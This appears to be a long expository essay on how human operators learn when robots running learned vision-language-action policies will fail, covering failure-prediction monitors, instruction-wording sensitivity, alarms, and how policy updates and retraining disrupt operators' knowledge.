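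Other patterns appear in the model's internal features, the numbers it computes between receiving an image and producing an action. *SAFE* plotted these numbers for one model and found that failing runs from different tasks fell in the same region. It then trained a small network to turn such numbers into a failure score and tested it on tasks that were not in the training data. In simulation, the better of two designs scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

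Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, looked for individual features in a model's internal numbers that go with failure. They ran the model, OpenVLA, 500 times on ten simulated kitchen and household tasks, and it succeeded in just over half of the runs. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which redescribes the internal numbers as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 30 runs in which one particular feature was most active, 29 failed. These runs came from four tasks, and in the examples the researchers watched, the arm hovered almost motionless near the object it was supposed to move.

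Here the monitor and a person could rely on the same pattern, since an operator can learn that an arm hovering beside a coffee pot is probably stuck without access to the feature. A monitor is more useful when it can detect a problem before a person can see it. *SAFE* marks the moment in each failed run when a person would say that the robot had failed or needed help, and reports that its detector may be able to raise an alarm earlier.

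Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, built a monitor that uses two signals a person can't see. To detect unfamiliar camera images, they trained one network to copy the output of another, using only images from successful runs. The copy is less accurate for unfamiliar images, so the difference between the two outputs measures how unfamiliar an image is to the policy. Policies can often handle new scenes, though, so an alarm at every one would be useless.

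The second signal is uncertainty about what to do next. The monitor samples many possible actions from the policy for the same image and checks whether they form clear groups. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the policy may be able to carry out either plan, even though the actions differ widely. If they are scattered in all directions, the policy probably has no workable plan. The monitor raises an alarm only when both unfamiliarity and uncertainty stay high for some time.

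An operator sees only the action the robot carries out. A smooth move to the left looks the same whether nearly all the other possible actions also went left or were scattered at random, so operators can't learn to tell these cases apart by watching. Constraint attunement, the idea that experts learn to notice regularities that matter to their goal, can help operators only with regularities they can perceive.

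Monitors also learn from far better data than operators do. For its experiments with a real robot arm, *SAFE* collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and labelled every run. Woowa Brothers' operators receive a task only when a delivery robot needs help. They may notice that many stuck robots have just reversed twice, but if they never see the robots that reverse twice and then continue without trouble, they can't tell whether reversing twice is a warning sign. Trainees could learn more from recordings of both successes and failures than from a year of handling emergencies.

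Some early predictions may also be less impressive than they seem, because success rates differ widely between tasks. Rogers and colleagues could predict a run's outcome better than chance within its first 80 steps, long before most failures became obvious. But OpenVLA succeeded in 80 percent of its attempts to put a book away and only 12 percent of its attempts to put two coffee pots on a stove. A monitor could therefore do fairly well by recognising the task, and an operator could easily learn which tasks usually fail.

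Researchers disagree about how general a robot policy's internal features are. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study classed fewer than one in 200 of OpenVLA's features as general and concluded that most responded only to a narrow set of runs or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this result to the earlier study's method, which averaged everything the model computed for an image. When they analysed each part of the image and each word of the instruction separately, they found many features that kept their meaning in new runs and on an unfamiliar task. If the earlier conclusion is closer to the truth, operators may have to learn many of a policy's behaviours one scene at a time.

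### Triggers that nobody would suspect

What an operator has learned about a robot applies to situations like those they have seen, but the policy may group situations differently than the operator does. People who work together share a sense of what matters, so if a colleague can park beside a blue van, nobody wonders whether they can park beside a white one. Ahmed and colleagues note that vision-language-action models with excellent results on standard tests can fail sharply after a change in the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position. An operator might not notice such a change, let alone expect it to matter.

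The wording of an instruction can have a similar effect. Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026), in *Same Goal, Different Words*, tested three world-action models, which produce robot actions together with predictions of what the cameras will see next. In 864 simulated runs, a robot arm had to arrange objects on a table. The researchers worded each goal in three ways and returned every object to the same position before trying another wording.

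In one task, the robots had to move a mustard bottle to the right of a box of raisins. They succeeded in 20 of 24 runs when the instruction asked for the bottle to be to the right of the box, but in only two when it asked them to move the bottle so that the box was to its left, which means the same thing. Across all tasks, the success rate was 12.2 percentage points higher when the description of the goal started with the object to be moved.

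An operator who discovered this might decide to always mention that object first. This would help on average, but it would make results worse for placing a cube behind a bowl, where the models did better with the other wording. So the rule may have exceptions that are as hard to discover as the rule itself.

The cause of a failure would also be hard to guess from the robot's movements. Abbas and colleagues tested the language component of one model separately and found that it reversed left and right in the instruction about the mustard. If the same mistake occurred during a run, the robot might skillfully place the bottle on the wrong side, and an observer might blame its vision system. The researchers caution that their language tests do not establish why the runs failed.

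These results leave open whether operators can learn such triggers. Anyone who saw both wordings tried in the same scene would notice the difference between 20 successes and two. Researchers can arrange this by resetting a simulation, but an operator in Seoul never sees the same pavement twice with only one detail changed. If a robot stops at a ramp on a wet evening, the operator can't tell whether the cause was the ramp, the reflections on it or the robot's angle of approach. Most people would assume it was the ramp. If it was actually the reflections, they would be surprised when the next robot stopped at a puddle.

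How much operators can learn by watching a robot therefore depends on how often its policy's failures result from things people would naturally notice. The studies of internal features and rewordings used table-top and kitchen tasks, mostly in simulation, so they can't show how often this happens with pavement robots. The wording of an instruction would not affect a delivery robot that receives its destination as a position on a map, but changes in light or viewpoint could.

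### Supplying what operators cannot discover

If operators can't find a policy's error boundary by watching, its developers could describe it to them. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how people without robotics training use such information. Robot foundation models are general-purpose policies meant to carry out a wide range of requests, including untested ones. Developers usually report how often a model succeeds at each task, but less often report how it fails.

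The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11, mainly for incomplete or careless answers. The rest considered 16 household tasks from published robot evaluations. For each task, they saw a request, a picture of the robot before it started, and some combination of four kinds of information:

- the robot's estimated success rate on the task;
- a description of how it would probably fail;
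- its success rate on a similar task;
- a description of how it had failed at that similar task.

Participants said how confident they were that the robot would succeed, then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The "estimates" were results from real tests, so they were more accurate than a robot's own estimates are likely to be.

Only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions, and even with it they were right 61.9 percent of the time. Someone who always predicted success would have been right about 66 percent of the time, because the researchers chose between the success and failure videos according to each task's real success rate, which averaged about 66 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers never asked for a yes-or-no prediction and counted neutral answers as predictions of failure. But it suggests that an accurate success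 rate does not by itself make people good at predicting a single attempt.

Descriptions of failures did not improve predictions, although most participants considered them useful. The participants may have been right, because the study measured only whether people could predict success or failure, and an operator also needs to know what to watch for. Someone who has read that a robot tends to pick up the wrong bottle can check which one it is reaching for, even if they can't predict whether it will make the mistake this time.

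The study tested judgement based on supplied information rather than expertise built up through practice. Participants considered each task only once, and the tasks came from several models, so they had little chance to become familiar with any one model. Eight people said they would like to watch the robot attempt a task repeatedly. In a smaller study, 14 people watched a real robot arm repeatedly put soup cans on a shelf. But the arm ran a policy trained for that one task rather than a foundation model, and each session lasted no more than ten minutes. The researchers asked people which information they would find useful, but did not test whether watching had made them better at predicting what the robot would do.

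### Alarms and explanations as added cues

An alarm can let an operator act on a hidden pattern. Most participants in Jiang's study said they would rather have the robot ask for help than decide for themselves when to step in. But an alarm is useful only if it comes while the operator still has time to respond.

Rogers and colleagues identified the point of no return in each failed run, after which the policy succeeded in no more than about one attempt in ten. They found it by restoring the simulation to earlier moments and letting the policy try again from there. They then counted how often their monitor raised an alarm before that point. The monitor raises an alarm when its estimate of the chance of failure reaches a threshold, which its designers can adjust.

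| Estimated chance of failure that triggers an alarm | Failures with an alarm before the point of no return | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 64% |
| 70% | 55% | 25% |
| 90% | 33% | 14% |

OpenVLA failed in almost half of its runs, so even a crude alarm would often have been correct. If a robot failed in only 10 of every 1,000 runs and the alarm performed as in the bottom row, the operator would receive about 139 false alarms and three timely warnings per 1,000 runs, and would probably soon start to ignore them all. A sensitive alarm may therefore be worth having only for a robot that fails often.

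An alarm without a reason also leaves the operator to work out what is wrong. Ahmed and colleagues tried to supply the reason. In their example, a robot arm closes its gripper before reaching a bowl. A person watching can see the mistake but can't tell whether the policy misjudged where the bowl was or closed the gripper too soon. The researchers linked the policy's internal features to descriptions such as "the gripper is near the bowl" and "the gripper will close next". If the feature for closing is active but the one for being near the bowl is not, they conclude that the policy closed the gripper too soon.

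They tested whether these features affect what the robot does by holding them at a high value while the robot worked. For 12 of 14 types of movement in OpenVLA, this made the arm move in the expected direction in at least 92 percent of steps, compared with at most 25 percent normally. In another model, the same method moved the arm along the right line but in the opposite direction. A feature can therefore be a reliable sign of an action without having the effect its name implies.

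A language model then turned the active features into a short written diagnosis. The alarms worked well in simulation, but the diagnoses were less reliable. They identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, and in three of eight failures on a real robot tasked with placing a pot and its lid on a stove. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the limited list of descriptions the system can use. They did not test the diagnoses on operators, for whom a fluent but wrong explanation might be worse than none. An operator who reads that the robot has misjudged a distance may stop looking for the real problem, much as a familiar template can constrain a chess master's analysis.

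Operators also have little time to react. On the stove task, the best monitor raised an alarm in 8 of 11 failed attempts, typically about two seconds before the person in charge stopped the arm. That might be enough for someone who is already watching and only has to press a button. Viewers in Lu's driving study took 7 to 12 seconds to form a picture of the traffic, so an operator who has been looking at another robot would need much more warning.

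If long-term working memory theory is right, an operator could store a correct explanation of the robot's behavior with the rest of the scene and use it as a retrieval cue after an interruption. But a wrong explanation would be just as easy to store, and the operator might then clearly remember something that never happened.

None of the studies cited here tests whether operators use long-term working memory when they supervise robots that run on learned policies. An experiment could compare two groups of operators who know the same streets equally well, where only one group has worked with the robot's policy. Both groups would watch a robot, deal with another for two minutes, and then return to the first. If the group that knew the policy remembered more about what the first robot had been doing and predicted its next action better, their practice with the policy would have helped. Like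 other interruption experiments, this one would also need a third group, who know the policy but first see the robot when the others return to it.

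## What policy updates do to an operator's knowledge

An operator's knowledge of what a robot's policy tends to do is reliable only while the policy keeps behaving the same way, and developers retrain policies to change their behaviour. Suppose an operator has learned over several months that a robot that reverses twice will not free itself. After an update, the robot may often free itself on a third attempt, so taking over at the second reversal wastes the operator's time. An update is more dangerous if the robot used to cope with upright scooters and no longer does, because the operator will hand back control in front of one and turn to another robot.

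### When a familiar sign changes its meaning

Practice makes people fast mainly when signs keep the same meaning. Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin showed this in 1977 by having people search rapid displays for target letters. Under consistent mapping, target letters never appeared as distractors, while under varied mapping a letter could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. People eventually learned to spot a target almost at once with consistent practice, however many letters they had to check, but their search stayed slow and laborious with varied practice.

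Shiffrin and Schneider also reversed a mapping that people had learned. For 2,100 trials, the targets came from one part of the alphabet and the distractors from another. When the researchers swapped the two sets, people needed nearly 1,000 trials to get back to the level where they had started. Their earlier practice now hurt their performance, because the letters they had to ignore still drew their attention.

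Searching for letters is much simpler than supervising a robot, so the card game bridge, which requires planning, is a closer comparison. In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play bridge against a computer under altered rules. Some changes were superficial, such as new names for the suits, while a deeper one altered which player led the next round. The deeper change hurt the experts more than the novices, presumably because the experts had built their plans around the old rule. *Expertise as mental set*, a paper on creative problem solving, suggests that highly practised knowledge can make experts less flexible in a new context.

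The same paper describes a study of accountants who had just read about a tax law that ruled out certain standard business deductions. The experts were less likely than novices to apply the new law correctly. They had the information they needed, so their difficulty was overriding an old habit. If nobody tells an operator what a policy update has changed, the operator is worse off than the bridge players or the accountants. With an opaque policy, the developers may not know what has changed either.

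Expertise doesn't always make people rigid, though. Bilalić (2008) studied the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps people from choosing a better but less familiar one. Chess players looked for the best move in positions that had both kinds of solution. The familiar one blocked even experts, but the effect was weaker in stronger players. The rules of chess hadn't changed, so these players could still use their knowledge to find the better move. An operator whose robot has a new policy may have no knowledge that still applies.

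### A more accurate system and a worse team

In software engineering, a new version is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, extended this idea to what users have learned about a system. They imagine a doctor whose computer system predicts with 95 percent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust its predictions about elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and follows its bad advice.

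To test the idea, the researchers paid online workers to play a game with an AI assistant called Marvin. In each round, the worker saw an object, such as a blue square, and Marvin labelled it defective or not. The true labels were random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves. They could only learn Marvin's error boundary, for example that it mislabelled every blue square.

Workers earned 4 cents for accepting Marvin's label if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press "compute", which gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted would earn 0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0 cents per round on average. To make money, workers had to learn when to trust Marvin.

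The game lasted 150 rounds, and at round 75 an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. For one group, the error boundary stayed the same. A second group got a compatible update, which limited Marvin's possible errors to small blue squares instead of all blue squares. A third group got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously judged correctly. The compatible update improved workers' results. Workers with the incompatible update did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new boundary. Both new boundaries involved three features instead of two, so the extra complexity can't explain the difference.

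The payments made this outcome more likely. Someone who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per round before the update and 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the update would earn that person an extra 15 cents, which is less than the 16 cents that a single misplaced acceptance cost. Bansal and colleagues chose a heavy penalty to imitate high-stakes work. If a mistake means only that a robot blocks itself for a minute, a better but incompatible policy might well be worth having.

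### Measuring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score. It is the share of the cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

*C* = (cases that both models get right) ÷ (cases that the old model gets right)

A compatibility score of 1 means that the update has introduced no new errors. To see what ordinary retraining does, the researchers trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, for three tasks: predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. More data improved every model, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest-scoring model, which predicted hospital deaths, was wrong in 60 percent of the cases its predecessor had got right.

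The score of 0.40 needs care because the researchers measured improvement by how well a model ranked cases by risk, rather than by how many it got right. If the old model is right in a share *a* of all cases, a new model with that score is right in at most 0.4*a* + (1 − *a*) of them, even if it corrects every old error. That is a gain in accuracy only if *a* is below 62.5 percent. The old model was also crude, since it was trained on only 200 examples, and a mature policy retrained on a little more data would presumably change less.

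For a robot that seldom fails, the score can instead look excellent even when the operator's knowledge is out of date. The table compares two invented updates, with the robot tested on the same 1,000 situations before and after each one.

| | Weak policy | Reliable policy |
|---|---|---|
| Situations the old version handled | 600 | 980 |
| Situations the new version handles | 700 | 990 |
| Situations both versions handle | 350 | 970 |
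| Compatibility score | 350 ÷ 600 = 0.58 | 970 ÷ 980 = 0.99 |
| Remaining failures that are new | 250 of 300 | 10 of 10 |

The update to the weak policy raises its success rate by ten percentage points but makes it fail in 250 situations where an operator could have learned to trust it. The updated reliable policy scores 0.99, but all of its failures occur in situations where it used to succeed. An operator who had learned its 20 old weaknesses would watch for trouble in 20 situations where it now succeeds, and would be unprepared for every failure that does occur. The last row of the table may matter more to operators than the score.

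Bansal and colleagues also define a stricter, personal kind of compatibility, which counts only the cases where a particular user trusts the system. This is closer to what an operator needs, but developers would have to know what each operator believes. Bansal and colleagues admit that this may be too difficult when many people use the same system.

Applying the score to robots raises another difficulty. Marvin gave one answer per object, whereas a robot makes a long series of movements and may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next in nearly the same scene. If a policy succeeds at random in 90 percent of its attempts, even two tests of the same version will give a compatibility score of about 0.90. Developers would have to run each version many times in each situation and compare the success rates.

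### Retraining from operators' corrections

Robot developers now retrain policies on data from robots at work. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that this has recently become practical at scale for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy according to how well its actions turn out. The survey describes one method that learns from human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and experts' interventions together. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) treats deployment as a source of continual improvement rather than the end of training, so the operator's takeovers help change the policy.

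*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two people supervise twelve robot arms. A teleoperator wears a virtual-reality headset and steers any robot that needs help. A floor operator walks among the robots, decides when one needs a takeover and puts the objects back afterwards. The system retrains the policy once it has collected enough new data, not on a fixed schedule.

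The researchers say that floor operators come to know exactly when the policy is likely to fail, because they watch it for long periods. An operator of delivery robots would want this kind of expertise, although the researchers did not test it. Unlike Woowa Brothers' operators, floor operators see successes as well as failures. They also use what they know to speed up retraining, by setting up scenes in which the policy often fails so that the teleoperator can show it what to do. If this works, the weaknesses they know best disappear first.

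The results show how quickly a sign's meaning can change. The table gives the success rate and average time per attempt for the three tasks that went through two rounds of retraining.

| Task | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 20%, 72 s | 45%, 85 s | 80%, 67 s |
| Load a microplate reader | 30%, 83 s | 45%, 91 s | 90%, 78 s |
| Move four test tubes | 35%, 93 s | 55%, 105 s | 95%, 93 s |

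After the first round, the robots succeeded more often but took longer. Zhai and colleagues explain that the policy had learned from the teleoperator how to recover from its mistakes, but still made many of them. After the second round, it made fewer mistakes. A floor operator who had learned to call for a takeover after a bad grasp would have been right at first, but after one update the policy would often have recovered from the same bad grasp on its own.

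Updates can also make an error boundary easier to learn. By the end, an operator could have learned in an afternoon that most of the remaining failures with the microplate reader happened when the robot tried to open the lid, and that a robot that got past this step usually finished the task.

An operator who still expects a failure that has disappeared will mostly just be too cautious. New failures are more dangerous, and retraining can cause them in tasks that nobody meant to change. Zhai and colleagues note that training only on the newest data often makes a policy worse elsewhere and can make it lose abilities it had learned. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which describes a fleet of up to 96 robots, gives an extreme example. A policy for assembling a stool succeeded in 63 percent of trials. After further training on human corrections from a single robot, it succeeded in 2 percent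 of trials on two other robots. The researchers suggest that it had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Any test before release would catch so large a drop, but a loss of a few percentage points in one kind of situation could easily go unnoticed until an operator came across it.

### Updates every few minutes

Some robot fleets replace their policy many times a day during training. In *SOP* (2026), ten robots restocked shelves, folded laundry and assembled boxes, and people took control when a robot was about to fail. A central computer published a new version of the policy every 25 training steps, and each robot loaded the latest one between attempts. Experiments lasted three hours. With four robots on the restocking task, the policy succeeded 80 percent of the time after 72 minutes. *Never Too Late for Force* (2026) describes a robot whose policy changed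 every 100 training steps while an operator watched for stalls and excessive force.

The 96-robot fleet received a new policy version every 500 steps during runs of seven to eight hours. If a run used all 10,000 steps in its planned learning schedule, the fleet received 20 versions, about one every 22 minutes. Robots could also run different versions at the same time, so two identical machines side by side might respond differently to the same obstacle, and an operator could easily attribute a habit to the wrong robot.

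No study cited here measures how long operators need to learn a robot policy's error boundary. Zhai and colleagues report that training a teleoperator often takes weeks or months, but that is mainly skill at steering. Marvin's users settled down again within 75 rounds, but their boundary involved only three visible features and they got feedback after every choice. A robot policy is unlikely to have such a simple boundary, and it produces fewer failures to learn from as it improves. The 96 robots completed about 24 attempts per minute, or roughly 530 in 22 minutes. At the fleet's initial success rate of 79 percent on packing phones, operators would have about 110 failures to learn from before the next version arrived. At the final rate of 98 percent, they would have about nine, spread over 96 robots.

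This comparison may exaggerate the problem, because the size of the changes in behaviour matters, not how often the policy is updated. Twenty small updates in a day could leave most of an operator's knowledge accurate, while one large update a year might make it obsolete. Small changes may go unnoticed, though, because people are poor at noticing changes they aren't looking for, and no single update would give them a reason to look. These were also training runs, and a company could let the policy change rapidly for a few days, then freeze it and give operators months to learn how it behaves. Pavement robots in commercial service may well follow that pattern, but *Learning While Deploying* argues for letting the policy continue to learn.

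Retraining also reduces operators' practice at taking over. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected data in rounds and kept the policies fixed within each round, which gives people a stable period to learn. As a robot learned to draw a mahjong tile, human takeovers fell from seven of eight attempts in the first round to none of seven in the fourth. These are small numbers from one task, but retraining is meant to reduce takeovers. In the fourth round, the operator would have had a new policy to understand and no takeovers to learn from.

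### Updates that keep old behaviour

Developers can train a new version to avoid new errors. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training objective:

*L*c = *L* + *λ* · *D*

Here *L* is the ordinary loss, which measures how wrong the new model is. *D* is the same loss counted only for examples that the old model got right, and *λ* sets the extra weight on those examples. A mistake on one of them adds 1 + *λ* times as much to the total loss as the same mistake on any other example. The researchers also tried making the new model imitate the old one everywhere, but this pushed it to copy the old model's mistakes too. In their tests, they could make updates considerably more compatible before performance fell much, but very high compatibility noticeably reduced performance.

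Robot developers already use related methods to stop a policy from losing abilities. One version of HELP retrains the policy on the new data and all the data from earlier rounds. Another version multiplies each example's loss, *L*, by exp(−*L*/*τ*), where *τ* sets how strongly the update discounts examples with high loss. An example whose loss equals *τ* gets a weight of 0.37, and one whose loss is three times as large gets 0.05. Unfamiliar movements, such as some of the recoveries a teleoperator demonstrates, therefore have little effect at first and more as the policy's loss on them falls.

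These methods protect success, but an operator also relies on knowing how the robot will move. A robot that used to wait beside a blocked pavement and now reverses may reach its destination just as often. The update would then be perfectly compatible by a score based on success, but it would still surprise an operator who expected the robot to wait. Developers could also penalize changes in the robot's movements, but this would hold back improvements, since a better policy has to move differently in some situations.

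Updating less often is a simpler way to give operators more time with each version. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested this with 16 robots that packed phones. The success rate was 87 percent with a new version every 500 steps and 80 percent with one every 1,500. With 120 trials for each, that difference could be chance, so a slower schedule may lower the success rate only slightly. Updating every 100 steps gave only 75 percent. But the researchers chose these intervals to suit the training, and even the longest would give an operator only about an hour with each version.

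### Notes, practice and lasting knowledge

A company could also tell operators what has changed. Developers can find the changes by running the old and new versions in the same simulated situations and listing those in which the outcome or behaviour differs. If the robot is reliable, the list of new failures could be short enough to read. But reading it may not help much. The expert accountants still applied the old rule after reading about the new one, and written descriptions of a robot's failures didn't improve people's predictions in the study by Sheidlower and colleagues.

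Practice with the changed cases seems more promising, because it lets people respond to the old sign in the new way. HELP's floor operators already know how to set up scenes that give the policy trouble. After an update, they could stage the same scenes, or watch recordings of them, to find out which of their expectations still hold. This would also replace some of the practice they lose as takeovers become rarer. It works best for weaknesses that operators already know about, so they would need the developers' list to learn about new ones.

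Operators keep their old knowledge when they learn the new behaviour. If LTWM theory is right, "reversed twice" becomes a cue for two predictions, much as "the altitude for this flight" became a cue for both 7,000 and 9,000 feet. Recency favours the newer prediction, but that doesn't help when robots with both versions are on the street, or when the company goes back to an earlier version after a bad update. A version number beside each robot's camera view would give the operator another cue for choosing between the predictions, provided they had learned which behaviour belongs to which version.

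Operators can also rely more on their knowledge of the street, which updates don't change. The categories they use to store a scene, such as the goal, the completed steps and the reason for the stop, should still apply after retraining too, though the usual reasons for stopping may change.

After an update, operators would be less sure when to let the robot carry on alone. Until they had seen how the new version behaves, it would be safer to step in earlier and watch for longer after handing back control, as if they were novices again. This takes a few minutes with one robot, but an operator with more than 20 may not have the time. A company that wants operators to be careful after an update may therefore have to give each of them fewer robots for a while.
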